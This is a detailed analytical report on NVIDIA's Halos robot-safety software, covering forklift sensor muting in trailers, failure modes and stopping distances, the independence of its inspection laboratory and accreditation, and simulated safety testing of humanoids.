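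The Safety AI Monitor checks the same video for signs that a camera has become unreliable. During installation, it records each camera's normal brightness, contrast, sharpness, level of detail and colour. NVIDIA's example commands allow five minutes for this. In operation, the monitor compares new images with that record. NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)* lists the problems it can detect, including blocked or fogged lenses, poor focus, abnormal lighting, corrupted video and lost connections. The monitor treats every camera as untrusted until it has produced a sustained run of healthy images.

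The Safety Event Integrator then merges reports that probably describe the same worker. It scores how closely two events match in time, place and attributes such as object type. With the default weights in NVIDIA's *SEI Configuration*, the score is:

similarity = 0.4 × time + 0.4 × place + 0.2 × attributes

The integrator merges events that score at least 0.4. Suppose two cameras report the worker 50 milliseconds apart. The default time tolerance is 10 milliseconds, so the time score is close to zero. If the place score is 0.9 and the attributes match perfectly, the total is still about 0 + 0.36 + 0.2 = 0.56, so the integrator merges the two reports.

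NVIDIA writes in its launch post that events must meet a "high confidence threshold", but the 0.4 setting applies to how similar two reports are, not how likely the detector is to have seen a real person. An event that matches no other can still pass through unmerged, so a single camera's sighting should be enough to restore the forklift's protection.

The integrator also marks events more than one second old as stale, and the next component ignores them. This prevents an old "all clear" from overriding newer information, but it can also discard a late warning.

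That next component, the Safety Decision Maker, is a finite state machine, a program that is always in one of a few defined states and switches between them only when defined events occur. It can run on IGX Thor's safety island. NVIDIA also supports running it on the main processors or an ordinary server, without the island's protection.

### The trailer-loading example, state by state

The central rule in NVIDIA's *Integration Guide* is a few lines of code. The decision maker mutes the forklift's safety system if the forklift is in the trailer, the count of people in the trailer is zero and nobody is in the restricted area. Otherwise it sends an unmute command. The table applies that rule and the fault handling in NVIDIA's guides.

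| Situation | Command | Forklift's own safety system |
|---|---|---|
| Forklift outside the trailer | Unmute | On |
| Forklift inside, nobody in the trailer or restricted area | Mute | Off |
| Forklift inside, worker enters the restricted area | Unmute | On |
| Forklift inside, at least one person counted in the trailer | Unmute | On |
| One camera unreliable, others healthy | Usual rule, ignoring that camera's events | May stay off |
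| All safety-relevant cameras unreliable, or a serious software fault | Unmute and error, repeated | On |
| Fault cleared, but nobody has released the safe state | Unmute and error, repeated | On |

An unmute command restores the forklift's sensors but does not itself stop the forklift. To trigger a stop, the sensors then have to detect the worker or some other obstacle. Inside a trailer, the forklift will probably stop even if they miss the worker, because they tend to misidentify the walls as obstacles.

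Version 1.3 of the blueprint added the last two rows. After a serious fault, the decision maker holds the safe state until the forklift's controller sends a resume request. In NVIDIA's example, an operator triggers that request by typing "release". NVIDIA tells operators to check the area themselves first, because the decision maker checks only for its own faults.

Restarting the example program that receives the commands also automatically sends a release request. If the fault has cleared, the decision maker accepts the request and resets its internal state. That reset presumably sets the count of people to zero, even if somebody is still in the trailer. The forklift's own sensors are on then, but the rule could mute them the next time the forklift enters, with that person still inside.

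### How far a worker walks before the forklift stops

The restricted area has to be large enough for the system to react before the worker reaches the forklift. The calculation is the same as in the earlier stopping example, plus allowances for reach and measurement error. The times below are assumptions for illustration, not NVIDIA's measurements.

| Step | Assumed time |
|---|---|
| Camera and person detector | 0.3 s |
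| Merging events and deciding | 0.2 s |
| Delivering the command and reactivating the forklift's sensors | 0.3 s |
| Braking | 1.2 s |
| Total | 2.0 s |

At 1.6 metres per second, the worker covers 3.2 metres in 2.0 seconds. If the forklift is backing out at 1 metre per second, it travels 0.8 metres before it starts to brake and another 0.6 metres while it slows steadily to a stop. Together they close a gap of 4.6 metres, so the edge of the restricted area has to be at least that far from the nearest place a moving forklift could be, before any allowances.

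Slow messages increase the distance. The integrator accepts events up to one second old, so the camera step could take 1.0 second instead of 0.3. Worker and forklift would then close another 2.6 × 0.7 ≈ 1.8 metres, for a total of about 6.4 metres. The integrator also makes up to three attempts to deliver a decision request and by default waits up to 2 seconds for each response, for a total of up to 6 seconds, in which a worker can walk 9.6 metres.

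Neither the integration guide nor the deployment guide gives a total response time, so an installer has to measure it on the finished system. The installer needs to find the longest delay the system can have without going into its safe state, so a single good run is not enough.

### When the cameras miss a worker

The most dangerous case is when a worker enters while the forklift's safety system is off and the detector does not recognise them. The cameras work, the images are sharp and every program is running, so the Safety AI Monitor reports no fault and the decision maker leaves the safety system off.

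The guides do not give a miss rate for the person detector. If a worker enters the area once in every four hours of muted operation, the detector could miss at most one entry in 250,000 and still stay under the hourly limit for SIL 2 or PL d.

Showing with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than one entry in 250,000 would take about 750,000 independent test entries without a miss, in conditions that represent the real dock. This is because a system that makes no errors in *n* independent trials has a true error rate below about 3/*n* at that confidence level. That many trials would be impractical with real people, which is one reason to use the synthetic camera streams that NVIDIA supplies for testing. Not every missed entry would injure someone, but the forklift's sensors provide no backup while they are off.

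Counting mistakes can have the same result. The decision maker adds one when a person crosses the tripwire into the trailer and subtracts one when a person leaves. If the tracker tracks two workers walking in side by side as one person, the count returns to zero when one of them leaves, and the decision maker can mute the forklift while the other is still inside.

A late message could have the same effect. Suppose a worker walks through the restricted area into the trailer, but the network delays the tripwire event by more than a second. The decision maker ignores the event, so it never adds the worker to the count. Once the worker has left the restricted area for the trailer, the rule again permits muting.

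### What the Safety AI Monitor can catch

The monitor is useful for gradual problems that people might overlook, such as condensation building up on a lens. It learns each camera's normal appearance, so the same settings do not have to suit both a dim corner and a bright doorway. It reports a change only after the problem has lasted for some time, which avoids constant false alarms but adds a delay. NVIDIA's description of the monitor does not include the length of this delay.

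The monitor checks image quality, not whether the detector interpreted the image correctly. A worker crouching behind a pallet hardly changes the image's brightness or sharpness, so these checks are unlikely to reveal that the detector missed the worker. A frozen camera could also pass if its last image was clear, and NVIDIA does not list frozen images among the monitor's faults. A maker would need to confirm that the installation uses Halos Core's separate checks for frozen images.

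If the lens is already dirty during the five-minute learning period, the monitor may record the dirty view as normal. If someone later knocks the camera, the picture may still be sharp even though the restricted area no longer lines up with the floor. NVIDIA advises installers to repeat the learning period whenever a camera's position or scene changes, but this depends on someone noticing the change.

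Adding cameras helps when one worker blocks another or a rack hides part of the dock, but it helps less when the cameras fail for the same reason. Suppose each of two cameras misses one crouching worker in 100. Both cameras feed the same neural network, so if half of all misses come from a posture that the network does not recognise, both will miss the same worker about once in 200 cases, compared with once in 10,000 if their errors were independent.

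A power cut could darken every camera at once, although the monitor should detect that. All the cameras may also depend on one network switch, one message system and one computer. Clock errors are another shared weakness, because the integrator calculates an event's age from its timestamp. If the camera system's clock were two seconds behind, fresh events would look stale. A clock error present from the start would probably prevent the forklift from ever being muted, because the decision maker would ignore the forklift's entry. An error that developed while the forklift was muted could cause the decision maker to ignore a worker's arrival.

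### Falling back to the forklift's own sensors

NVIDIA says that when these failures occur, the system falls back to the forklift's onboard safety sensors. The principle is sound, because a forklift with its sensors back on is as well protected as one without the building cameras. The onboard sensors also often work differently from the cameras. A laser scanner, for example, doesn't need the warehouse lights. The trailer is a good place to try the method because it normally has a single entrance that the cameras can cover.

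The fallback helps only if the software detects a problem and the unmute command reaches the forklift. NVIDIA wrote in June that when the monitor flags an unfamiliar or degraded image, the decision maker reactivates the robot's onboard safety. The later guides for version 1.3 describe a weaker fallback, in which the only camera fault listed as triggering the held safe state is the failure of all safety-relevant cameras. If one camera fails, the decision maker discards that camera's events and continues with the others. If that camera was the only one with a clear view of the trailer's entrance, a worker could walk in while the forklift stayed muted. Installers should test for this by covering one camera at a time and checking whether the forklift's sensors come back on.

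A newer component, the Perception Container Monitor, checks whether the detection software is working. In version 1.3, a fault from this monitor makes the decision maker log incoming events without acting on them. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* say that this suppresses decisions instead of triggering a safe state, and that NVIDIA has not validated the behaviour for safety use. If the forklift is already muted, the decision maker could log a worker's arrival without responding to it. The component is a preview, and installers can leave it out.

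Lost messages are a more general problem. The deployment guide acknowledges that Kafka errors can result in no events instead of an alarm. The decision maker cannot distinguish this from an empty dock. It enters the safe state if decision messages stop arriving, but the integrator also sends routine status messages every five seconds, which show only that the integrator is running and not that the cameras are still reporting people.

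With the shipped settings, the integrator takes about 250 seconds to detect that the program passing it camera events has stopped responding. NVIDIA suggests lower settings for systems that need faster detection, which would cut the delay to between 15 and 25 seconds. A worker can still walk 24 metres in 15 seconds, which is more than the length of a trailer.

The connection to the forklift has a similar weakness. If it breaks, the forklift can't receive an unmute command, though the decision maker logs a warning when a command goes unacknowledged for 3 seconds. NVIDIA's example receiver waits for ten missed heartbeats, about 55 seconds, before it raises a fault. The launch commands in the deployment guide raise the limit to 100 missed heartbeats, about nine minutes, but NVIDIA says to use that setting only for demonstrations.

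A maker could avoid much of this by making the mute expire. The forklift would turn its sensors back on unless it received new permission every few tenths of a second, based on recent evidence from every camera covering the area. If the software crashed or a cable was cut, the protection would then return without any command. Industrial safety protocols such as FSoE already handle stop signals in roughly this way.

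### What the muting rules require

Machine-safety standards allow muting, the temporary suspension of a safety function. Muting is common where a conveyor carries pallets through a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the machine when something breaks them. ISO 13849 requires that muting expose nobody to a hazard, that other means keep people safe during it, and that every suspended safety function be restored afterwards. The parts that perform the muting must not reduce the reliability required of the safety function they suspend.

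That last requirement is hard for the blueprint to meet. If the forklift's person detection has to meet PL d, the muting system must be at least as reliable, including the cameras, the neural network, the message system and the connection to the forklift.

Designers of light curtains also commonly use two independent signals to start a mute, so that one faulty sensor can't start it alone. The forklift example checks three conditions, but all three come from the same detection software. A signal from a different technology, such as a floor mat or a laser scanner at the trailer's entrance, would be a more independent check. A pressure-sensitive bumper that stays on during the mute would limit the harm if both the cameras and the software failed.

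Under ISO 13849, the restart after a protective stop is also a safety function. It should require a deliberate manual action, normally taken from outside the danger zone with a view of the area. An automatic release request after a program restarts fits poorly with this requirement, so a maker would probably need to remove it.

TÜV Rheinland has inspected the trailer example as a safety concept. The installer would still have to show that the finished system meets these requirements at a particular dock.

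### The licence and what an outsider can check

The blueprint's licence is more restrictive than an open-source one, although NVIDIA's product page and GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Halos for Robotics to improve robot AI compute and safety* both describe the blueprint as open source. An earlier edition of NVIDIA's *Release Notes* also called the version 1.2.1 code open source. NVIDIA has since rewritten the entry to explain that the files carry proprietary licence headers and that publication "does not place the source under an open-source license". Outsiders can read the code but should not assume they may distribute a corrected version.

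The software is also unfinished. NVIDIA labels version 1.3 early access and warns that some features are still in alpha and should not be used in production. On 29 October 2026, it added source files for version 1.4 to its download catalogue. NVIDIA's *outside-in-safety* places these files under the company's own software licence. The firmware for running the decision maker on the safety island requires a separate sign-up.

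NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* adds that the trailer example supports only one forklift. If two enter the area, the software may not reliably match a command to the right one. At a busy dock, it could mute a safety function on a forklift that has a worker next to it.

Publishing this much is still valuable. Most of the problems above are visible only because NVIDIA explains its timeouts and decision rules in detail. A confidential system could have the same problems without customers or researchers knowing.

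The second worked example monitors the distance between a person and a humanoid. The decision maker receives events in batches and should send one command for each batch. NVIDIA warns integrators not to let a harmless event overwrite a critical one, but in the integration guide's code excerpt, each event in a batch replaces the command chosen for the previous event. If the batch lists a worker 0.8 metres from the robot and then another 5 metres away, the excerpt ends with "normal operation" and never sends the stop command.

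According to NVIDIA's *Safety Event Integrator (SEI)*, the integrator gives priority to the most severe events, which may make that order more likely. The excerpt is simplified and the error may not be in the full program, but anyone adapting it should check. An easy fix is to keep the most cautious command in the batch.

A reviewer can't tell from the code how often the detector misses workers, whether the installer put the cameras in the right places or how quickly a particular forklift brakes. In *Deploy the Safety Core*, NVIDIA expects customers to adapt the decision maker to their own equipment and safety policies, so a review of NVIDIA's version does not cover the modified one in use at a warehouse.

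### From forklifts to humanoids

The humanoid example uses Agility's robot Digit. The software signals normal operation when a person is more than 2 metres away, a slowdown when they are 1 to 2 metres away, and an emergency stop when they are closer than 1 metre. An integrator can change the distances or apply the rules to other robots.

This is a safer use of building cameras than the forklift example because it does not involve muting. The cameras add a way to slow or stop the robot, and its own sensors stay on, so it still has its usual protection if the building system misses someone. The cameras could be especially helpful when a humanoid carries a large box that blocks its view.

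But the example distances are too short for many humanoids. A worker walking at 1.6 metres per second covers the last metre in about 0.6 seconds, even if the robot is standing still. If the robot needs two seconds to kneel, as in the earlier example, the worker covers 3.2 metres before it finishes, so the stop command would have to come well before the point where NVIDIA's example starts to slow the robot. A robot that can stop walking and keep its balance could use a shorter distance, but its maker would have to measure how long stopping takes.

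The humanoid example is also less mature. NVIDIA labels it a preview and supplies it with a synthetic dataset of a 20-by-20-metre warehouse with four cameras. The example combines the camera views into a single overhead map, and events from that map don't identify the camera they came from, so when the Safety AI Monitor flags one camera, the decision maker can't discard the events that depend on it. NVIDIA also lists a known fault in which one camera stops delivering images and corrupts the whole map.

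The method suits humanoids that work in a fixed area, such as a packing station or loading dock, where an installer can cover every approach with cameras and measure the delays. A humanoid that moves around a large site would need cameras along its whole route, and each blueprint installation supports at most eight. Most homes would not have such cameras, so a robot there would have to rely on its own sensors.

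## Outside inspection: what NVIDIA's laboratory, accreditors and certifiers check

Buyers of a robot built on Halos can seldom measure its failure rates or test its person detector on thousands of workers, so they rely on other organisations to examine it. NVIDIA's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab inspects how a robot maker has used NVIDIA's parts. A certifier such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions then decides whether the finished robot meets a safety standard. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American organisation, checks that NVIDIA's laboratory is fit to do inspections.

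An inspector reports whether an item meets stated requirements, while a certifier formally attests that a product conforms to a standard. The requirements for an inspection can come from a published standard, a contract or a company's internal specifications, according to ISO's (2026) summary of ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. NVIDIA itself wrote the document that its laboratory uses for most robot inspections.

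### From NVIDIA's laboratory to a certifier

For the worker who steps out from behind a rack, the route to a certified stopping function would look roughly like this, based on the procedure in NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI*:

1. The maker asks the laboratory to inspect how the robot uses Halos. At a first meeting, the inspectors share the checklists they will work from.
2. The inspectors carry out a series of audits. They might check that the maker connected the chip's error pin to a safety microcontroller and scheduled the self-tests. Each audit ends with a written list of open points.
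3. The laboratory issues a report and an inspection certificate.
4. The maker takes both to a certifier, along with the rest of its evidence, such as its hazard analysis, the failure rates of the brakes and the measured stopping times.
5. The certifier decides whether the complete system conforms to the standard, and grants or refuses the final certificate.

NVIDIA's inspectors work from documents. Cole's *NVIDIA Launches DRIVE AI Systems Inspection Lab, Achieves New Industry Safety Milestones* described the laboratory's original job as checking car makers' software and systems on NVIDIA's DRIVE AGX platform. NVIDIA expected to add a testing component later, but its current description of an inspection doesn't include one. Inspectors can see from a circuit diagram that a maker chose the compact T5000 module and left out the microcontroller. But if the maker only timed the robot empty-handed,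 neither the diagram nor the maker's test report will show that it takes three seconds to kneel while holding a heavy box.

NVIDIA describes the IGX module, Halos Core and the Halos applications as "preassessed", so the certifier doesn't have to start with the chip. In its June 2026 press release, NVIDIA named six certifiers that recognise the laboratory as part of their certification process: TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD, UL Solutions, exida, SGS and CertX. It didn't define recognition, which could mean that a certifier treats the laboratory's report as one piece of evidence or that it skips some of its own checks. SGS bought CertX in December 2024, according to the Swiss investment agency GGBA, so the six certifiers belong to five groups.

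### What ANAB has accredited

ANAB attests that the laboratory has the technical competence and management system to produce valid inspection results consistently. ANAB (2026) adds that its accreditation verifies impartiality. An accreditor typically looks at the inspectors' qualifications, procedures, records and handling of complaints. Accreditation gives a maker some reason to expect the same checks from any of the laboratory's inspectors. The accreditor doesn't examine customers' robots, so accreditation is not evidence that any particular robot is safe.

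ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) took effect on 2 January 2025 and expires on 2 January 2027, so NVIDIA has to renew it within weeks. ANAB originally listed seven fields of inspection, nearly all specific to cars. On 6 June 2025 it added four for the IGX computer, two of which concern farm machinery. The table shows those four and the one original field that could also apply to a robot.

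| Field | What the inspectors compare a product's documents with | Underlying standards |
|---|---|---|
| Functional safety in general | NVIDIA's IGX application note | IEC 61508 |
| Safety-related machine controls | NVIDIA's IGX application note | ISO 13849 |
| Controls of farm and forestry machines | NVIDIA's IGX application note | ISO 25119 |
| Partly or fully autonomous farm machines | NVIDIA's IGX application note | ISO 18497 |
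| AI in safety-related functions | The AI standards themselves | ISO/PAS 8800, with ISO/IEC TR 5469 as background |

The application note is the confidential document of example designs and advice that NVIDIA supplies to IGX customers. An inspection against it can reveal that a maker ignored NVIDIA's advice, but is less likely to reveal a mistake in the advice. If the note recommended a monthly self-test when a walking robot needed a daily one, a maker who scheduled monthly tests would have followed the note. The inspectors would notice the problem only if they redid the calculation using IEC 61508.

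The scope doesn't include ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, or any requirement about balance. ANAB (2025) listed humanoids as a possible application when it announced the extension, "covered by IEC 61508". Since that standard doesn't specify which protective functions a humanoid needs, a laboratory could inspect the robot's person detection thoroughly without checking where the robot lands when it falls.

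The main AI reference in ANAB's scope is ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO wrote for road vehicles. The scope also includes ISO 21448, the car standard that deals with missed detections, but only for NVIDIA's DRIVE products. This is a serious gap for robots, because the scope sets no robot-specific limit on failures to detect people. An inspector can still use the general AI field to ask about training data and test results.

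The June 2025 scope has a similar gap in cybersecurity. Its cybersecurity entries all refer to DRIVE documents and the road-vehicle standard ISO/SAE 21434, but NVIDIA says the laboratory will also inspect the cybersecurity protections of Agility's humanoid, Digit. That inspection would fall outside the scope. ANAB can extend a scope at any time and keeps the current one on its website, where a maker can check it before paying for an inspection.

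According to NVIDIA's page on the laboratory, 80 countries, including China, recognise ANAB. This makes it easier for a foreign certifier or regulator to accept an inspection report, but the robot still has to meet each country's own rules before it can be sold there.

### The "world's first" claim

In its press release, NVIDIA calls the laboratory "the world's first ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB)-accredited program" for the functional and AI safety of physical AI (AI that controls machines). According to ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026), it is "ANAB's first accredited inspection program for the safety of physical AI systems".

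Both can be true, because the first programme that ANAB accredited is also the world's first ANAB-accredited programme. But "world's first" suggests a comparison with programmes accredited by any body, and ANAB compares the laboratory only with others it has accredited itself. In its launch post, NVIDIA dropped the ANAB qualification and called the laboratory the first programme worldwide with accreditation for AI and functional safety in both vehicles and robots. That may also be correct, since few organisations would want that combination, but ANAB's statement doesn't establish it.

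Being first is little evidence of quality. It means that ANAB had no earlier programme of the same kind to compare with NVIDIA's. The accreditation was nearly 18 months old when the two organisations announced it alongside Halos for Robotics on 22 June 2026, and its extension to robots was a year old.

### Is the laboratory independent?

The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, under which ANAB accredited NVIDIA, divides inspection bodies by their ties to the things they inspect:

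- Type A bodies are independent third parties. They don't design, make, supply or use the items they inspect.
- Type B bodies are in-house departments that inspect only for their parent organisation.
- Type C bodies belong to an organisation that designs, makes, supplies or uses such items, and they may inspect for outside customers.

ANAB's certificate lists NVIDIA's laboratory as a "Type C (Second Party) Body", the category for organisations with a commercial interest in what they inspect. As safeguards, a Type C body has to separate responsibility for inspection from its other work, and the person who designed or supplied an item may not normally inspect it.

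NVIDIA has not always been clear about the laboratory's lack of independence. On its current product page, NVIDIA writes that the laboratory "independently reviews" Halos systems. In ANAB's 2025 announcement, Riccardo Mariani, NVIDIA's vice president of industry safety, promised "rigorous, independent evaluation" of partners' technology. Mariani is also the laboratory's contact on the accreditation certificate. "Impartial", which NVIDIA uses elsewhere, is a better description, because an inspector who works for an interested company can judge fairly but is not independent of it.

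In March 2026, ISO published a new edition of the standard that reduces the categories to two, Type A and Type non-A. *New ISO 17020 Standard Introduced* (2026), from CITA, an international association of vehicle inspectors, explains that every inspection body must now be impartial, whichever type it is. ANSI's *2026 Revision of ISO/IEC 17020* describes more explicit requirements for identifying, managing and documenting risks to impartiality. NVIDIA's laboratory would presumably become Type non-A. The safeguards may be stronger, but a buyer will learn less from the new label than from "Type C" because it also covers in-house departments that never inspect for outsiders.

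Inspection bodies have three years to move to the new edition, according to *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition* from UKAS, the British accreditor. In April 2026, ANAB promised guidance on the change in *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available* but gave no dates. ANAB may therefore renew NVIDIA's accreditation in January under the old edition.

### The conflict of interest

NVIDIA sells the computer, writes the application note, inspects whether the maker followed it and issues the inspection certificate. It therefore has a financial reason to pass robots that use its chips. At NVIDIA's list price of $5,499 for a T5000 module, a customer planning 10,000 humanoids would spend about $55 million. An inspector who refused that customer a certificate could delay the whole order.

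The laboratory may also advise the makers it inspects. 杨 reported in *英伟达发布Halos软件，加速人形机器人商业化安全认证*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that NVIDIA's engineers would check products in advance and help adjust the engineering where necessary. This would help a small company with no safety department. But people who helped fix a design tend to be less critical of it, so NVIDIA would need different staff for the advice and the inspection.

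ANAB says accreditation exists to deal with this problem. In the announcement by ANSI, the standards institute that owns ANAB, ANAB's executive director, Doug Leonard, argued that a safety evaluation deserves little weight unless the evaluator can show that it is competent and impartial, and that accreditation is the way to show this. ANSI's president, Laurie Locascio, said in NVIDIA's press release that the accreditation confirms both qualities. ANAB can withdraw its accreditation if the laboratory breaks the rules, which would embarrass NVIDIA considerably. But an accreditor sees only a sample of a laboratory's work, and favouritism would be hard to spot in a report that leaves out an awkward question.

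NVIDIA knows its Thor chip better than anyone outside the company, so its inspectors may find integration mistakes that a general certifier would miss. It also has a financial reason to inspect strictly, because an accident involving a humanoid it had inspected could cost it far more than one lost order.

The best protection is that NVIDIA doesn't make the final decision. NVIDIA says its laboratory "complements" outside certifiers, and a maker has to satisfy one of them before calling its robot certified. A certifier with thousands of other customers can reject one humanoid without losing much business. It also checks the robot's brakes, hazards and stopping distance as well as NVIDIA's parts.

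This protection is weakest for the work that the laboratory has already done. A certifier who reads a favourable report on how the maker integrated Halos has little incentive to repeat the inspection, since the arrangement is meant to avoid repetition. According to NVIDIA's press release, the laboratory's more than 40 members include certification bodies. TÜV Rheinland also examines NVIDIA's own parts and offers to certify the robots built from them. Certifiers commonly assess both components and finished machines, but if TÜV Rheinland overlooked a fault in IGX Thor, it might rely on that same assessment when certifying the robot. A cautious maker could use a certifier that had not worked on the parts and have it repeat a few of the laboratory's checks.

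The laboratory could also strengthen NVIDIA's hold on the market if certifiers come to expect a report from the company. *Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway* (Liang, 2026) raises this possibility in its title.

### Inspected, assessed or certified?

Outside bodies have also examined NVIDIA's parts, and NVIDIA's descriptions of this conflict. The table takes each part's status from the June 2026 press release, except for the trailer-loading concept, which appears in the launch post. The last column gives the wording NVIDIA uses elsewhere.

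| Part | Examiner | Standard | Status in June 2026 | NVIDIA's wording elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thor chip | TÜV SÜD | ISO 26262 | Inspected | "Safety-assessed" transistors |
| Halos Core, for cars | TÜV SÜD | ISO 26262 | Inspected | "Certified to automotive safety standards" |
| Halos Core, for robots (within Halos OS) | TÜV Rheinland | Not named | Inspection under way | "Safety-certified" (Halos OS) |
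| IGX Thor | TÜV Rheinland | Not named | Inspection under way | "Certified hardware" |
| Holoscan Sensor Bridge | TÜV Rheinland | Not named | Inspection under way | Protocol "up to SIL 2" |
| Trailer-loading concept | TÜV Rheinland | Not named | Inspected as a safety concept | Same |

TÜV Rheinland's three unfinished inspections were for "functional safety certification readiness", meaning the inspectors were checking whether the evidence would support an application for certification. The relevant standards are probably IEC 61508 and ISO 13849, which NVIDIA cites for robots throughout its material.

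The description of Halos Core changed around the launch. The text GamesBeat carried that day used the phrase TÜV SÜD's "certification of Halos Core", while the release on NVIDIA's investor site uses "inspection". The launch post still calls the software certified. NVIDIA may have been thinking of its certificate for DriveOS 6.0, which wouldn't cover Halos Core. Until NVIDIA produces a certificate for the version on sale, a robot maker should assume that TÜV SÜD has only inspected it.

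The inspection status of IGX Thor is less clear. NVIDIA's February 2026 brief listed a TÜV Rheinland inspection report among the computer's safety documents, and Huang had mentioned TÜV Rheinland's inspection of IGX eight months earlier. Yet the wording in June 2026 was that TÜV Rheinland "is inspecting" IGX Thor. The earlier report may cover a previous IGX model or an early stage of the work. Either way, NVIDIA has not shown enough to support the phrase "certified hardware".

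The whole route to certification depends on the preassessed parts. NVIDIA claims in its launch post that assessments by the two TÜV companies "confirm compliance across both domains", cars and robots, but according to the press release of the same day, the robot inspections weren't finished. A maker who signed up that summer was relying partly on the car assessments and partly on unfinished robot inspections.

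NVIDIA also awards its own label, "Halos Certified". According to its page on the laboratory, the label means that a product has passed document inspections by NVIDIA's experts. These are second-party inspections, but a buyer could easily mistake the label for certification by an outside body. In July 2026, NVIDIA introduced the scheme as "NVIDIA Halos Certification". By November it had rewritten the introduction to describe reports and certificates for "subsequent certification activities", which is more accurate, but it kept the label.

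Other companies have added to the confusion. When the Taiwanese computer maker NEXCOM joined the laboratory in 2025, Digital Engineering 24/7's *NEXCOM Joins NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2025) called NEXCOM a "certified member", based on the company's press material. Joining gives a company access to inspections but doesn't mean that any of its products has passed one.

NVIDIA holds certificates from outside bodies. For example, TÜV SÜD certified its cybersecurity process for automotive chips and software under ISO 21434. That certificate covers how NVIDIA's engineers work on cars, so a robot maker can cite it as evidence of good practice but not as evidence about a robot.

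### What outsiders can read, and whether any robot has passed

ANAB's certificate and scope, the most informative documents in the chain, are public, but the inspection reports are not. NVIDIA lists the TÜV Rheinland report in the safety documentation for IGX Thor but does not publish it, and the laboratory gives its own reports to the companies that request them. A warehouse operator can therefore confirm that ANAB considers the laboratory competent but cannot find out what the laboratory found.

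NVIDIA could publish a one-page inspection summary without revealing its chip designs. The summary could name the exact hardware and software versions, the standard and integrity level, the conditions of use and any points the inspectors left unresolved. A buyer could then see, for instance, whether an inspection of IGX Thor covered the T5000 module or only the larger T7000 board.

NVIDIA has not announced any complete robot that a certifier has approved by this route. Agility was still preparing Digit for final third-party certification in June 2026. When a certificate does appear, what it covers will matter more than the fact that it was issued, because a certifier could attest that a humanoid's person detection meets IEC 61508 without covering falls.

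Certifiers are also starting to use NVIDIA's technology. On 21 October 2026, TÜV SÜD and the consulting firm Accenture presented a concept called the Physical AI Safety Suite, according to 财联社's *德企TÜV SÜD与埃森哲联合英伟达推进物理AI安全认证 生产设施投产时间有望提前30%* (2026). It would use AI agents and simulated copies of factories to assess a site's layout, a robot fleet's movements and the safety of each robot's work. TÜV SÜD would remain responsible for the independent assessment and certification, and it expects that the digital process could bring new production facilities into operation up to 30% sooner. The companies have yet to show that such an assessment finds as many hazards as a site visit. TÜV SÜD would also have to check NVIDIA's simulations against measurements on real robots, because an error in the simulator could otherwise end up in both the maker's evidence and the certifier's.

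## Simulated tests: what virtual robots and synthetic scenes can show about safety

Simulation lets a robot maker run tests that would be too dangerous with real people. The maker can test a million times whether a humanoid stops when it meets a worker at a blind corner. Many makers already train their robots in NVIDIA's simulators, so they have a virtual copy to test. The results are useful only if the simulated robot, worker and floor behave much like real ones, and if the test measures harm as well as whether the robot finished its job.

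### How NVIDIA's tools produce a test

Isaac Sim models a robot and its surroundings in short time steps, typically a few milliseconds each. In every step, a physics engine calculates the forces on each object, including friction and contact, and moves the objects accordingly. A renderer draws what the robot's cameras would see. The robot policy receives these images along with simulated joint readings, and the simulator applies its motor commands in the following steps.

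Isaac Lab runs thousands of simulated robots in parallel on graphics processors. *Isaac Lab*, by Mittal, Guo and colleagues, describes using it for whole-body control, movement and delicate handling. According to Docca, version 3.0 lets developers switch between two physics engines, NVIDIA's PhysX and the open-source Newton, which can model cables, cloth and many-jointed hands. In one test of camera-guided handling, version 3.0 with Newton trained robots up to 2.5 times as fast as version 2.3 with PhysX.

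Having two engines is also useful for safety. If a humanoid stops in time under PhysX but topples onto the worker under Newton, the result depends on the engines' approximations, and the maker needs a real test to find out what the robot would do.

Simulated tests also need models of the sensors. In 2025 the German sensor maker SICK was adding its lidars, safety scanners and cameras to Isaac Sim, according to The Robot Report. These models help only if they include the sensors' weaknesses, such as delay, noise and poor returns from dark clothing.

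NVIDIA's Cosmos world models generate video instead of calculating physics. A world model learns from recordings how scenes tend to change, then predicts the next images from a starting scene and a robot's actions. In March 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced Cosmos 3, which combines scene generation, visual reasoning and the simulation of actions in one model. A maker could generate versions of the same aisle with steam, a flickering lamp or a worker in a dark coat, and check whether the person detector still works. But generated video contains no masses or forces, so a maker can't use it to measure how hard an arm hit a shoulder. The model might also wrongly drop a worker from the scene once they are behind a pallet, and the test would then record a missed detection when nobody was there to detect.

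In a hardware-in-the-loop run, a real controller receives simulated inputs. NVIDIA describes such a setup for its building-camera blueprint, in which Isaac Sim generates synthetic camera streams and the resulting commands feed back into the real system. These runs can reveal delays that don't show up in pure simulation, for example, if the chip takes 200 milliseconds to process an image under full load instead of the 50 its designers assumed. The drawback is that a real controller can't run faster than real time, so each simulated hour takes an hour to test.

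NVIDIA says the established robot makers FANUC, ABB Robotics, Yaskawa and KUKA, which have more than 2 million robots installed, are adding Isaac simulation to the software they use to test production lines virtually.

### Testing a worker who steps out from behind a rack

A safety test needs a scenario, a range of conditions and a pass criterion. For the worker behind the rack, it could work like this, with illustrative figures:

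1. The tester places a rack at the corner of an aisle. The humanoid approaches at 1 metre per second carrying a box, and a worker walks out towards it at 1.6 metres per second.
2. From run to run, the simulator varies the worker's height, clothing, posture and speed, the lighting, the weight of the box and the grip of the floor.
3. The renderer produces camera images with noise and delay, and the robot's own detection software processes them.
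4. When the software detects the worker, it commands a stop. The physics engine calculates how the legs and the box move until the robot is at rest.
5. The simulator has the exact position of every object, so it can log the smallest gap between robot and worker, the stopping time and the force of any contact.
6. The robot passes if it comes to rest before the gap falls below 0.5 metres, without falling over or dropping the box. Completing the delivery does not count towards a pass.

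Suppose the cameras and software need 0.3 seconds to react and the robot then slows steadily to a stop over 1.2 seconds. In those 1.5 seconds the worker covers 2.4 metres and the robot 0.9, so the gap shrinks by 3.3 metres. If the rack hides the worker until the robot is 3 metres away, the robot is still moving when they collide, and the run fails even though the detector worked correctly.

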